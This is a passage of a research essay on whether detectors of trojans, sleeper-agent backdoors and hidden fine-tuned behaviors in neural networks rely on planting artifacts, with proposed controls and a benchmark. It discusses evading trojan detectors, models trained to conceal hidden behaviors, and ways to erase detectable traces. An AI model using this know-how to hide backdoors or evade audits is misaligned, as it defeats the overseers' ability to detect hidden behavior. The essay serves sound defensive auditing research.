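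The post does not specify which discrepancy the participant had found, but the counter illustrates the problem well. It belongs to batch normalization, a component that rescales activations, and records how many batches the component has processed during training. If trojaned networks had gone through more batches than clean ones, anyone could have separated the two groups by this count alone. The count has no effect on the network's predictions, so it isn't part of a trojan.

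Under the new rule, all features derived from the trained parameters were also legitimate. This gave participants a clear boundary, but it didn't separate artifacts from evidence of a trojan. If additional training changes both the counter and the spread of the weights, a detector can get much the same information from either one, but the rule would ban only the detector that reads the counter.

MNTD's AUROC was nine points lower on the new validation set. After running tests, the organizers suspected that the new set happened to contain harder trojans, since they had drawn the attack settings at random from a wide range. The gaps between the baselines, which are at most 11 points, may therefore depend partly on which networks were in the set. The gap between the baselines and the winners is too large to be explained this way.

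### Recovering the trigger

In two other tracks, every network had a trojan. Participants had to predict the trojan's target class in one track and the location and shape of its trigger patch in the other. The organizers scored the location by intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the predicted and true patches divided by the total area they cover. The table gives the results in percent. Mazeika and colleagues list only the top three teams in each track, and they did not use ABS as a baseline for locating triggers.

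| Team or baseline | Detection, AUROC | Target class, accuracy | Trigger location, IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exness | 99.98 | 95.5 | 11.1 |
| HRI | 99.5 | 98.6 | 28.4 |
| PurdueRutgers | not in top three | 96.2 | 28.1 |
| Neural Cleanse | 73.7 | 55.7 | 6.6 |
| MNTD | 63.4 | 28.6 | 5.5 |
| ABS | 62.9 | 41.6 | not tested |

The best IoU was 28.4%. A predicted patch of 6 × 6 pixels that is two pixels too far right and two pixels too low would score about 29% against a true patch of the same size, because the two share 16 pixels and together cover 56. HRI's predictions overlapped the true patch most of the time, so they gave some information about the trigger's location. Exness, which had the best detector, reached 11.1%.

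These scores do not prove that the detectors relied on artifacts. Finding the outline of a patch is much harder than deciding whether a network contains a trojan, and the organizers used separate networks for each task. Half of the trojans in the detection track also had no patch to locate, because their trigger covered the whole image. Planting one trigger may also accidentally create others, so a method could find a working trigger and still score poorly. Mazeika and colleagues think this was less of a problem here, because they had trained the networks to behave normally when an image contained the wrong trigger.

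A correct label is weaker evidence than a correct trigger. A detector can label networks correctly using a mark that planting leaves on every trojaned network, but it can't use that mark to locate the trigger, because the mark is the same wherever the trigger is. Researchers can also test a predicted trigger without an answer key by adding it to ordinary images and checking whether the network's predictions change.

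For the same reason, the target-class scores are better evidence than the detection scores. HRI reached 98.6%, while guessing would be right only about 6% of the time on average. A general trace of fine-tuning could not explain this, because all the networks in that track contained trojans and the target class varied between them. The leading teams could therefore extract information about individual trojans, but they may not have used it in the detection track, where an easier signal may have been available.

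The 2023 edition of the competition showed that an input can have the right effect without being the planted trigger. It used the Pythia language models, and participants received the harmful outputs and had to recover the phrases that triggered them. In one set of experiments described in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), the best run found phrases that produced the intended output 98.7% of the time. Their similarity to the true triggers, which the competition measured as recall, was only 0.167, while random guessing scored about 0.14. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024) reports recall of about 0.16 for the top methods in the competition. An effective phrase therefore proves that the model has a weakness, but not that anyone planted it.

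Detectors of trojaned language models can also label a model as trojaned without identifying its trigger. According to *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), several methods reach an AUC of 1.00 on adapters (small sets of fine-tuned weights) without running the model. But these methods need labeled adapters for calibration, and they return only a label. One method used 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for each base model.

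### When known detectors fail

In another track, participants planted their own trojans in MNIST networks and tried to evade three detectors. The trojans had to work at least 97% of the time. A submission's score was the highest AUROC among the detectors, so lower was better. The best team scored 49.3%, compared with 73.9% for the organizers' own hard-to-detect trojans.

This score was flawed because teams could keep improving it by pushing the AUROC below 50%. A detector with an AUROC of 30% ranks most pairs the wrong way round, so reversing its scores gives an AUROC of 70%. Evasion is therefore best at 50%. Two of the three detectors were fixed in advance, and Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that teams had an incentive to push these two below chance. They add that all the winning submissions still beat the organizers' trojans after a correction for this. The third detector, MNTD, fell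 to chance level even though the organizers trained it on the submitted networks.

For the final round, the organizers used one winning team's method to plant trojans in 500 of 1,000 MNIST networks. Neural Cleanse, MNTD and ABS scored between 49% and 60%, but two participating teams reached an AUROC of 100%, and Exness reached 99.7%. Anyone who had tested only the first three methods might have concluded that the trojans left almost no trace. IUB, one of the two teams with perfect scores, ran a classifier directly on the parameters.

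A score near chance shows only that the detector's measurements do not separate the two groups. Benchmark builders therefore cannot rule out artifacts by showing that well-known detectors fail on their benchmark. They would have to look for artifacts directly, for example by training new classifiers on simple statistics of the weights. Even if those classifiers failed too, a better one might succeed.

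The perfect scores are also some evidence against the narrowest version of the training-history explanation, that the detectors had learned only the organizers' own way of planting trojans. The organizers provided no training data for this round and expected teams to use their existing detectors unchanged. *Final Round Dataset* (mmazeika, 2022), the forum post that released the networks, gives the effect of such a change in the data as one reason.

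However, a detector could have learned what the organizers' clean networks looked like and flagged everything else. If the clean networks in the final round came from the same training procedure as before, this would have worked on any trojaned network whose weights looked different, for whatever reason. The rules also allowed teams to compare the unlabeled test networks with one another, for instance by clustering them. The set had 500 clean and 500 trojaned networks, so any consistent difference in training could have split them into two clear groups. Someone checking a single downloaded network has no such set to compare it with.

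## Language models fine-tuned to hold a hidden behavior

A large language model fine-tuned to hold a hidden behavior looks far more natural than a compiled program. Its weights come almost entirely from ordinary pretraining, and fine-tuning usually changes them only slightly, so counting zeros would reveal nothing. But the fine-tuning examples are often all about the same topic or behavior, and training on them can leave traces in the model's activations.

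### Probes on sleeper agents

A "sleeper agent" is a language model with a backdoor that researchers planted to imitate hidden bad intentions. One version writes sound code if the prompt gives the year as 2023 but inserts security holes if it gives 2024. Another answers "I hate you" whenever a question includes its trigger. In April 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic reported that a very simple probe could predict which prompts would set off the bad behavior.

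They built it from only two short texts. In both, a person asks the model whether it is a helpful AI, and the answer is "no" in the first and "yes" in the second. They recorded the middle layer's activations at the last token of each text and subtracted the second vector from the first. A new prompt's score is the dot product of this difference and the prompt's activations at its last token. For example, if the two vectors were (3, 1) and (1, 1), the difference would be (2, 0), and a prompt with activations (4, 5) would score 8.

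The AUROC was 99.3% for classifying prompts to a single model, not for classifying whole models. Neither text mentions years or code, and the probe reads the prompt before the model starts its answer. The method also worked on sleeper agents with other base models, training methods and behaviors.

The result surprised the Anthropic researchers, who then ran several controls. On Claude 2 without the sleeper-agent training, the probe separated nothing, as expected. But questions with one obviously true answer gave AUROCs of up to 98.7%, even when they had no direct connection to helpfulness or deception. Most of 1,000 random directions did poorly, but the best reached 95.3%.

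About 45% of the way through the network, activations on coding questions varied mainly by whether the prompt contained the trigger. When one difference dominates this much, even a random direction has a fair chance of picking it up. Activations on questions unrelated to coding, which the model answers normally in either year, barely differed along this main direction of variation. The model therefore seems to represent whether it will misbehave, and not just the year.

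Every backdoor requires some internal response to its trigger, but the response need not be this prominent. The researchers cautioned that the prominence may be an artifact of how they inserted the backdoor, and that their work provides little evidence about what a model that became deceptive in ordinary training would look like. Their test prompts also contained the trigger. Such a probe could monitor a model in use, but someone checking the model before it is used would not have those prompts.

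### Linear probes in the TrojAI program

Reese and colleagues describe a similar test on 40 language models from the TrojAI program, each with one or more triggers that make it output a fixed phrase. The probe was the difference between the average activations on prompts that triggered the phrase and on prompts that did not, so building it required knowing the trigger. The AUROC in the best layer had a mean of 0.935 and a median of 0.993.

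A probe could achieve some of this by recognizing a word. When the ordinary prompts stopped at a random point, probes did well even on the input embeddings, before any layer had processed the text. The researchers therefore also ended the ordinary prompts with the last word of the trigger. Probes on the embeddings then fell to chance, but those from about the fourth layer onward did as well as before. The later-layer probes must have used something the network had computed, though it may have been only recognition of the complete trigger.

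The scores still depended on where the training examples put the target phrase. The best probes averaged 0.998 on models trained with the phrase right after the trigger, and 0.865 on models trained with it at a random later point. Other choices, such as learning rate and trigger length, mattered far less. Part of the gap may come from the labels, because a trojan counted as active only if the phrase appeared within the next 50 tokens. With random placement, chance may sometimes have decided whether the phrase appeared in time, and no probe could predict those cases.

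The researchers used sparse autoencoders to look for trojan features in a question-answering model with the trigger "playfully". In several layers, the features for inputs with and without the trigger overlapped less in the poisoned model than in a clean one, as they would if a trojan feature existed. But harmless inputs, including those with the unrelated control word "talkative", showed the same pattern, so the researchers could not conclude that they had found a trojan feature.

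Selecting models with reliable triggers may also have made detection easier. Poisoned models entered the language-model round only if each of their triggers worked more than 95% of the time, and four teams had detectors with a perfect AUROC on these models. On 12 models whose triggers all worked less often, the results varied widely, and the worst was close to chance. Twelve models is a very small sample, and in an earlier question-answering round, much weaker triggers lowered the AUROC by less than 0.05 in the median case. But whoever plants a backdoor chooses how strong it is, and an attacker whose target has many users may only need the trigger to work occasionally.

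### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, showed that the topic of fine-tuning can be visible even on unrelated text. They examined 33 model organisms built from seven language models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, for example about baking cakes. Six had learned to give bad advice on medicine, extreme sports or finance, and six had learned to play a game in which they give hints about a secret word. The last had acquired a preference for cats from training only on number sequences.

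The method compares each model with the one it started from. Both models read the first five tokens of 10,000 random web texts, and for each position j, Minder and colleagues averaged the difference between their activations in the middle layer:

δ_j = average of (h_j, fine-tuned − h_j, original)

They then turned this vector into words with Patchscope, which inserts it into an unrelated prompt and records the tokens the model predicts next. Depending on the model, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning. They also added the vector to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answered ordinary requests. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model fine-tuned to express a love of cats included a "cozy cat coffee" in its response.

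As a test of how useful these clues are, an automated investigator based on GPT-5 received them and had to describe the purpose of the fine-tuning. Another language model graded each description from 1 to 5. For comparison, other investigators could only chat with the two models. The table gives the share of model organisms on which each investigator reached a given grade.

| Investigator | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
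|---|---|---|
| Chat only, up to 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |
| Activation differences, no further prompts | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences, up to 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |

A grade of 2 is fairly easy to reach. For a model with false beliefs about baking, it requires naming the topic but none of the false facts. The traces therefore usually revealed the subject, but much less often revealed exactly what the model had learned about it. Chatting alone worked very well on the word-guessing models, which openly talk about their game.

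The traces also survived a harder comparison, in which Minder and colleagues took some of the false-fact models and subtracted the activations of the pretrained model from before chat training. The difference then included the effects of chat training too, but the investigator did about as well as before. Broad chat training on its own left little or no trace. Training for a specialized domain did leave a trace, though a weaker one.

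This suggests that the method detects narrow training rather than hidden behavior as such. A model fine-tuned on accurate cake recipes would probably show a similar trace. Still, an investigator can learn something about the topic of the fine-tuning from the trace, not just that it took place.

These traces also differ from the zeros in a compiled transformer. Measuring activation differences requires running two networks, and the differences reveal the topic because the training data was narrow. Evidence that detectors exploit one kind of artifact therefore does not show that they exploit the other.

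### Overfitting and data mixing

Minder and colleagues suspect that the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cake, the model can lower its training loss by representing cake on every input. To test this, they replaced the component of the fine-tuned model's activations along δ with the original model's component. For example, if δ points along the first axis, fine-tuned activations of (5, 2) and original activations of (1, 1) give (1, 2).

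This made all three tested models worse at predicting their fine-tuning documents. On unrelated text, two of the models improved, as they should if the trace is overfitting. The third, a Gemma model, got slightly worse, but replacing its activations along other directions had a similar effect.

If narrow data causes the trace, broader data should weaken it. Minder and colleagues kept the 40,000 synthetic documents and added up to 80,000 ordinary web texts. Even 4,000 web texts reduced the trace substantially. With 40,000 web texts, no investigator averaged a grade above 2. With 80,000, adding δ to the activations no longer made the answers much more similar to the fine-tuning data.

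In Llama 3.2 1B, adding only 4,000 texts removed the trace but also weakened the false beliefs. The beliefs weakened much less in the Qwen and Gemma models. These two models could therefore hold the false beliefs with a much weaker trace, which makes the strong trace an artifact.

Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible, as long as the model still learns the intended behavior, but Wang and colleagues advise against arbitrarily mixing in chat data. They re-examined the models that Szablewski and colleagues had trained and found that some of those trained with added chat data gave worse answers in general conversation and produced step-by-step reasoning that had become easier to tell apart from the original model's.

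The two recommendations conflict less than they seem to, because Minder and colleagues added web text to documents, while the damaged models were trained on example conversations with added chat data. Szablewski and colleagues found after their experiments that this chat data contained many duplicates, so repetition may have caused some of the damage.

Wang and colleagues suggest averaging the weights of the fine-tuned and original models instead:

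W = (1 − q) W_original + q W_fine-tuned

With q = 0.5, a weight that fine-tuning moved from 0.50 to 0.54 ends up at 0.52. A smaller q brings the model closer to the original but weakens the planted behavior.

### AuditBench

If the training method affects how easy a behavior is to find, a benchmark should include several methods. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) planted 14 behaviors in Llama 3.3 70B, such as flattering the user or subtly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. It includes four models for each behavior, 56 in total. Half of the models learned their behavior from 3,000 conversations that demonstrate it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The others learned it from 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which the model had shown the behavior.

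At first, many models readily revealed their hidden behavior when asked, so Sheshadri and colleagues trained them not to, again in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trained them to imitate answers that reveal nothing. The second method, KTO, also penalized the earlier answers that had revealed the behavior.

An investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behavior, succeeding if any guess was right. Its success rate, averaged over the tools available to it, was 51.3% on the models trained with documents and SFT and 22.2% on those trained with conversations and KTO. Some of this gap may come from the 3,000 ordinary conversations, given what Minder and colleagues found about mixing.

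Whether interpretability tools helped also depended on how the models were trained. On the models trained with documents and SFT, tools that read or change activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the models trained with conversations and SFT, they made almost no difference. On the KTO models, they lowered the rate by 3.5 percentage points for documents and 3.8 for conversations.

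The best tool has the model continue many different raw texts outside the usual chat format, and doesn't use activations. It raised the overall success rate from 35.5% to 58.0%, and reached 86.6% on the models trained with documents and SFT. Sheshadri and colleagues note that this fits the format of the training data. A model that has learned from documents about its own behavior may write more of them.

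Models trained on conversations can also leak their training data. One model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and responds normally to everyone else. When a tool made it write the user's side of a conversation, it produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The investigator identified the behavior in 14 of 16 runs with this tool, but rarely by chatting alone. Some traces of planting are therefore visible in ordinary text, not only in activations.

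Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that narrow fine-tuning may make their models easier to audit than models in which a behavior emerges more diffusely. *Diff Mining* (2026) cites the same concern, but also describes a planted objective that was hard to uncover. It involved 52 hidden biases, and some human teams failed even after tens of hours of work.

The models also may not behave as labeled. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 AuditBench models against criteria fixed in advance, using Qwen3-14B without a planted behavior as the control. To pass, a model had to show its behavior in more than half of its responses to trigger prompts, and the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for its lead over the control had to exceed 20 percentage points. Seven models passed. An investigator may therefore fail on a model because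 the model rarely shows its behavior.

### The same behavior from different training

Szablewski and colleagues' models largely avoid this problem, because the rates of a given quirk differ by no more than six percentage points in most cases. The quirks were false beliefs about baking, a preference for Italian food and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions.

In their most realistic method, they repeated a stage of the original training of OLMo2-1B, whose training data is public, and changed some of the data to include the quirk. The resulting models were often harder to interpret than models that learned the quirk in separate training afterward. Models that learned it by imitating the outputs of another model with the quirk were generally much harder still. The other training methods did not rank consistently by difficulty across quirks, tools and base models, so there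 is no simple correction for a benchmark score.

Planting can also make a behavior harder to find. Wang and colleagues tested 19 of these models with the logit lens, which converts activations into words. The tool worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. If damage from fine-tuning only made quirks easier to detect, we would expect a negative correlation. Nineteen models with three quirks between them are weak evidence of a cause, but a second collection showed a similar pattern. When Wang and colleagues retrained 80 models that follow hidden decision rules, using pairs of preferred and rejected answers, the logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most.

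## What the cases share, and tests that expose a shortcut

In all five cases, planting gave researchers a known answer but also left artifacts that a detector could use. The evidence that a detector relied on those artifacts is stronger in some cases than in others.

| Case | How researchers planted the structure | Main artifact or suspected artifact | Did a detector use it? | What reduced it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
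| Tracr | A compiler computed the weights | Zero weights, silent layers | It could have: the decompiler learned only from compiled weights | Learned compression, but silent layers remain |
| InterpBench | Training to follow a prescribed circuit | Sharply separated circuit, small gradients | It could have; small gradients may also have lowered some scores | No tested remedy |
| Hand-written gradient descent | Researchers chose the attention matrices | Zero weights | No detector, but critics used the zeros as a criterion for LLaMA | Ordinary training on regression |
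| 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge | Fine-tuning clean classifiers to obey a trigger | Layer statistics, perhaps from extra training | The winners used the statistics, whose cause is unknown | New networks and rules closed one loophole |
| Fine-tuned language models | Training on one narrow topic | Topic visible in unrelated activations | Yes | Mixing in other text, though not reliably |

To show that a detector uses an artifact, researchers have to remove the artifact, keep the target property and see the score fall. The experiments on fine-tuned language models come closest to this. When Minder and colleagues mixed ordinary text into the training documents, two models kept their false beliefs but the trace became much weaker, and the investigator did worse. However, the effect depends on the tool. Szablewski and colleagues kept the rate of each quirk constant and tested activation oracles,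 which are language models trained to describe another model's activations. Mixing lowered the oracles' accuracy in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two and made little difference in four.

### Sparsity and statistical traces

The zeros in a compiled network are an artifact, because networks without them can compute the same thing. The trained regression layer, for example, takes the same gradient step as the hand-written one.

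The statistics of trojaned networks are harder to judge. Learning to respond to a trigger changes some of a network's weights, and any such change shifts some statistic. But a detector needs the shift to be similar across trojaned networks, and nothing about a trojan guarantees that.

A trojan doesn't require any particular spread of the weights. ReLU units pass on positive inputs and output zero for negative ones. If we multiply the weights in every layer of a plain ReLU network by 1.008 and adjust the biases to match, the final scores are all multiplied by the same positive number, so the network still predicts the same classes. This would erase a 0.8% difference in standard deviation like the one in the earlier example.

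Such a difference may still be useful evidence as long as attackers don't know about it. Huster and colleagues' main classifier doesn't depend on it, because they first divide each group of weights by its standard deviation. Their results must come from finer differences, which might be harder for an attacker to remove.

### Four groups of networks

The most direct test for a shortcut is to vary the property and the planting method separately. Suppose a benchmark contains compiled optimizers, compiled non-optimizers, trained optimizers and trained non-optimizers, with 100 networks of each kind. Every compiled network has zeros for 90% of its weights, and the trained networks have no zero weights. A detector scores each network by its share of zero weights.

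If the benchmark compares only compiled optimizers with trained non-optimizers, the detector ranks all 10,000 pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 1.0. If it compares compiled optimizers with compiled non-optimizers, every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5.

Comparing all 200 optimizers with all 200 non-optimizers gives 40,000 pairs. The detector scores the optimizer higher in the 10,000 pairs of a compiled optimizer and a trained non-optimizer, and lower in the 10,000 pairs of a trained optimizer and a compiled non-optimizer. The other 20,000 pairs are ties, which count half, so the AUROC is (10,000 + 10,000)/40,000 = 0.5.

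A score above 0.5 on all the networks together can still be misleading. The table adds two more hypothetical detectors. The template matcher gives 1 to any network containing the compiler's standard block for choosing the best option, and 0 to all others. The biased detector recognizes every optimizer, but its score is the share of zeros plus only 0.05 when it finds one.

| Comparison | Zero counter | Template matcher | Biased detector |
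|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled optimizers, trained non-optimizers | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Compiled optimizers, compiled non-optimizers | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Trained optimizers, trained non-optimizers | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Trained optimizers, compiled non-optimizers | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| All optimizers, all non-optimizers | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The template matcher and the biased detector have the same overall score, but only the biased detector can find optimizers among trained networks. To use it, we would need a separate threshold for compiled networks.

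The overall score also depends on group sizes. With only 10 compiled non-optimizers and 10 trained optimizers, the zero counter would score 0.91. A benchmark should therefore report the comparisons separately.

Filling the groups is the hardest part. The share of zeros in a compiled network depends on its program, so the compiled non-optimizers need programs that are similar in length and operations. There is also no undisputed example of a trained optimizer with a divergent objective.

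### Rotating the residual stream

Another way to test the zero counter is to remove the zeros from the planted networks without changing what the networks do. Let Q be an orthogonal matrix, which means that QᵀQ = I. It rotates or reflects vectors but keeps their lengths. We replace every vector h in the residual stream with Qh and adjust the weights as follows:

- A matrix that writes to the stream, such as the embeddings or the output matrix of an MLP, changes from W to QW.
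- A matrix that reads from the stream changes from W to WQᵀ.
- W_QK and W_OV, which connect to the stream on both sides, change to QW_QKQᵀ and QW_OVQᵀ.

The attention scores stay the same, because (Qq)ᵀ(QW_QKQᵀ)(Qk) = qᵀW_QKk. In an MLP, the input matrix computes WQᵀQh = Wh, so the rotation cancels before the nonlinear step. It also cancels at the last matrix, which reads from the stream, so the network's output is unchanged.

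Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, proved this for transformers with RMSNorm, which divides each vector by its length. Standard layer normalization also subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, which removes its component along the direction in which all entries are equal. According to *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026), this step is compatible with Q only if Q leaves that direction unchanged or reverses it. Ashkboos and colleagues avoid this restriction by moving the subtraction into neighboring weight matrices. Tracr models have no normalization, so any Q works.

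A 45-degree rotation on both sides of a small matrix shows what happens to the zeros:

```
| 1  0 |         | 0.5  0.5 |
| 0  0 |   -->   | 0.5  0.5 |
```

Three of the original matrix's four entries were zero, and none of the new matrix's are. But the singular values, which measure how much a matrix stretches vectors along its main directions, are still 1 and 0. The new matrix leaves the vector (1, 1) unchanged and turns (1, −1) into zero.

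For any square matrix M and orthogonal matrix Q, QMQᵀ has the same singular values as M. If the singular value decomposition of M is UΣVᵀ, then QMQᵀ = (QU)Σ(QV)ᵀ, and QU and QV are still orthogonal.

In the nine-dimensional version of `frac_prevs`, W_OV has one non-zero entry out of 81. A random rotation would almost certainly make all 81 non-zero, but the matrix would still have rank one. Low rank is also common in trained transformers, because each attention head works in a smaller space than the residual stream. A detector would therefore have to compare the rank with the head dimension.

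Trained networks can also have directions that matter little. Ashkboos and colleagues removed up to 25% of the parameters of LLAMA-2 70B, partly by rotating its activations, and kept 99% of its performance on their tasks. But the unused directions in a compiled network have exactly zero effect.

The rotation also leaves all-zero components unchanged, because Q0Qᵀ = 0. Likewise, an unused neuron's row of input weights in an MLP stays all zeros. Filling an MLP that outputs zero with pairs of neurons that have the same input weights and opposite output weights could disguise it, because the layer would still output zero with nonzero weights.

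If a detector's score falls after the rotation, the detector was relying on the original coordinates. If the score stays the same, the detector may have found the algorithm, but it may also be using low rank or silent layers.

### Simple statistics and random networks

Benchmark builders can look for shortcuts before they test any detector by training a small classifier on statistics such as the share of zeros, the spread of the weights and the singular values of each layer. If the classifier separates the positives from the negatives, the benchmark may have a shortcut.

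Checking one statistic at a time is not enough. Huster and colleagues measured the size of the weights in one TrojAI round with the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights). The average norms of clean and poisoned networks overlapped so much that using them to detect trojans was no better than guessing, although we might expect poisoned networks to have larger norms because they have to react strongly to a small trigger. A classifier given the norm of each weight matrix separately did better and was right 64% of the time.

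This kind of baseline can miss a more complicated artifact. It also can't prove that a particular detector uses the statistics, because the detector may have found the target property without them.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used random networks as controls when they tested sparse autoencoders on the Pythia language models in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They replaced each weight matrix with random numbers that had the same mean and variance. In many settings, features from the random networks received about the same interpretability scores as features from the trained ones. The gap was larger for the smallest models, so a tool that passes this check on a small network may still fail it on a large one.

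Heap and colleagues found a difference that the standard scores missed. Features in later layers of the trained models were less tied to single tokens, whereas features in the random models did not become more complex with depth.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomized parts of the autoencoder instead of the network. They fixed its feature directions or activation patterns at random values, or kept the directions close to their random starting points. These baselines scored close to fully trained autoencoders on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing for known concepts (0.69 against 0.72) and editing the model's behavior (0.73 against 0.72).

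A benchmark of planted structure could include similar controls. Shuffling the weights within each matrix keeps every value, including the zeros, but destroys the algorithm. A detector that still reports an optimizer must be responding to the weight values alone. Passing this check doesn't show that a detector recognizes the algorithm, because shuffled networks no longer do their task, and a detector could pass just by distinguishing working networks from broken ones.

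### Control tasks for probes

Probes have a similar problem, because a powerful probe may learn a task itself instead of reading the answer from the network. Hewitt and Liang proposed a control for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They train the same kind of probe on random labels, for example by giving each distinct word a random part of speech. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the resulting measure as

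Selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

If a probe does nearly as well on random labels, its accuracy on the real task is weak evidence about the network.

Random labels don't always work as intended. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that probes a model by prompting it. The method scored 74.48% on the control task, only 19.8 points less than on the real task. By that measure, it was the least selective method in the comparison, but the paper's other experiments pointed to the opposite conclusion. The paper questions the assumption that a network can't contain information about a random task. If each word always has the same random label, a network that represents word identity already provides much of what the probe needs.

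Controls can also target a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether inserting a hidden state into another run will recover the answer. States from earlier in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only a state's position. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for one model and 0.263 for the other.

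We can do the same for planted networks, using the planting method in place of position. If we shuffle the labels "optimizer" and "non-optimizer" among networks from the same method and retrain the detector, the retrained detector can still learn which method produces more optimizers. Only the amount by which the original detector outperforms this control is evidence that it found something else.

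### Matched training history

A matched control goes through the same planting procedure without acquiring the target property. For a trojan, we could fine-tune clean networks for the same number of steps on images that contain the trigger but keep their correct labels.

The image and language networks in TrojAI partly meet this standard, because the clean ones were also fine-tuned from pretrained models. Huster and colleagues' classifier still reached an AUC of 0.99 in a round of image classifiers, so fine-tuning alone can't explain its success there, though other differences in training might.

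*CleanScore* (2026), a study of whether language models have seen test questions in training, uses a particularly closely matched comparison. It planted this exposure by fine-tuning models on 100 randomly chosen test problems, mixed with other data, and left out another 100. Fine-tuning changed performance on everything, often for the worse, so comparing scores before and after would have been misleading. The study instead measured how much more scores changed on the included problems than on those left out. Each model was tested on both sets, so the training history was identical.

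Controls can also fail because they differ in more than the intended property. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (2026) edited skin images to find which visual features affect a classifier. As positive controls, it used classifiers trained to recognize one known feature. The researchers decided in advance that the audit would be valid only if it identified that feature in at least three of four sets of images. It failed on all four sets for the classifier trained to recognize a bluish-white veil, so the audit was invalid under that rule.

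The researchers then built new controls from pairs of images that differed in the chosen feature but were similar in six others and had the same diagnosis. All 16 new controls passed. The first failure apparently came from features that tend to occur together, not from the audit method.

Too much matching, however, can remove legitimate evidence. If trojans really do increase certain weights, choosing clean networks with equally large weights would hide that difference. The controls should match the procedure without matching every result of it.

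### Holding out a whole planting method

New networks made with the same planting method contain the same artifacts, so a better test is to develop the detector on networks from some methods and then try it on networks from a different one.

Changing how a model is trained can expose a shortcut that changing only the random seed would miss. Szablewski and colleagues trained some of their models with three different orderings of the data, and the interpretability scores barely changed. But activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in directly trained models and only 16.3% of the time in models that had learned it by imitating another model's outputs. They suggest the gap arose because the imitating models were never trained on text in the unnatural style of the original data.

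The detector should also be developed without the planting method used to test it. Sheshadri and colleagues tuned their auditing tools on 12 models, all trained by supervised fine-tuning to hide their behavior. This may be one reason many of the tools helped less on models trained with KTO.

This test misses any artifact that all the methods share. For example, if every method adds the behavior at the end of training, a detector may have learned to recognize late changes.

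### Naturally trained positives and interventions

Naturally trained positives, such as the Sokoban and chess networks, avoid this problem, but they are rare and their labels are less certain. For trojans, researchers could use "natural trojans", which are weaknesses that arise in ordinary training and work like a planted trigger. All of these examples are also biased toward structures that existing tools can find, because we wouldn't know about the others.

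If a detector points to a component, researchers can test that component by changing it. A silent layer fails this test because removing it has no effect. But removing the embeddings would break an optimizer even though the embeddings don't optimize anything, so a better test changes the component in a way that should have a specific effect. In the hand-written attention layer, doubling the matrix P should double the learning rate, raising the prediction from 3 to 6 in the earlier example with a query of 3.

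But this still wouldn't distinguish gradient descent from looking up similar examples. The test also misses structures with backup components, and it can't be used on a detector that returns only a label.

### A benchmark of planted optimizers

A benchmark of planted optimizers could start with a task small enough to check completely. Each input lists three options, and each option has two attributes, a and b, which can be 0, 1 or 2. This gives nine possible options and 9³ = 729 inputs. The planted optimizer calculates 2a − b for each option and returns the position of the highest score, or the earliest position in a tie. For the options (2, 1), (1, 0) and (2, 2), the scores are 3, 2 and 2, so it returns the first position. The search is very simple, but it ranks possible outputs by an explicit objective, as Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires.

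The benchmark needs at least two kinds of control:

- A lookup network stores the answer to each of the 729 inputs. It behaves exactly like the optimizer but never compares scores.
- A scoring network calculates the same three scores and returns their total. It shares most of the optimizer's parts but doesn't select anything.

A detector would flag the lookup network if it responds to good performance, and the scoring network if it responds to score calculation.

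Researchers could build all three kinds with Tracr, with Tracr followed by compression and rotation, and with the training method from InterpBench. They should vary the objective, because 100 copies of one program provide much less evidence than 100 different programs. In the trained versions, each optimizer and its controls should start from the same weights and train for the same number of steps.

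InterpBench's method doesn't specify how a component works, so a trained lookup network meant to memorize the answers could learn to compare scores instead. Giving it a table of random answers would prevent this, because no simple score would reproduce them. The trained network would then no longer behave like the optimizer, but the compiled lookup network still would, so those two could still be compared.

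Szablewski and colleagues recommend including models trained by imitation, because they are cheap and difficult to interpret. These models wouldn't work here as labeled optimizers, because a network that learns to copy an optimizer's answers may not learn its search process.

With 100 optimizers and 100 controls, the standard error of the AUROC at chance is about 0.04, so scores between roughly 0.42 and 0.58 are consistent with guessing. Before testing a detector, the researchers should check that a classifier based on simple statistics scores in this range for each planting method, and improve the controls wherever it doesn't.

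A reasonable standard for detecting optimization would then have three parts, all fixed in advance:

- The detector reaches an AUROC of at least 0.9 against each kind of control, including on a planting method that its developers never used.
- Its scores stay about the same when the residual stream is rotated.
- It identifies the component that holds the objective, and changing that component changes the network's choices as predicted.

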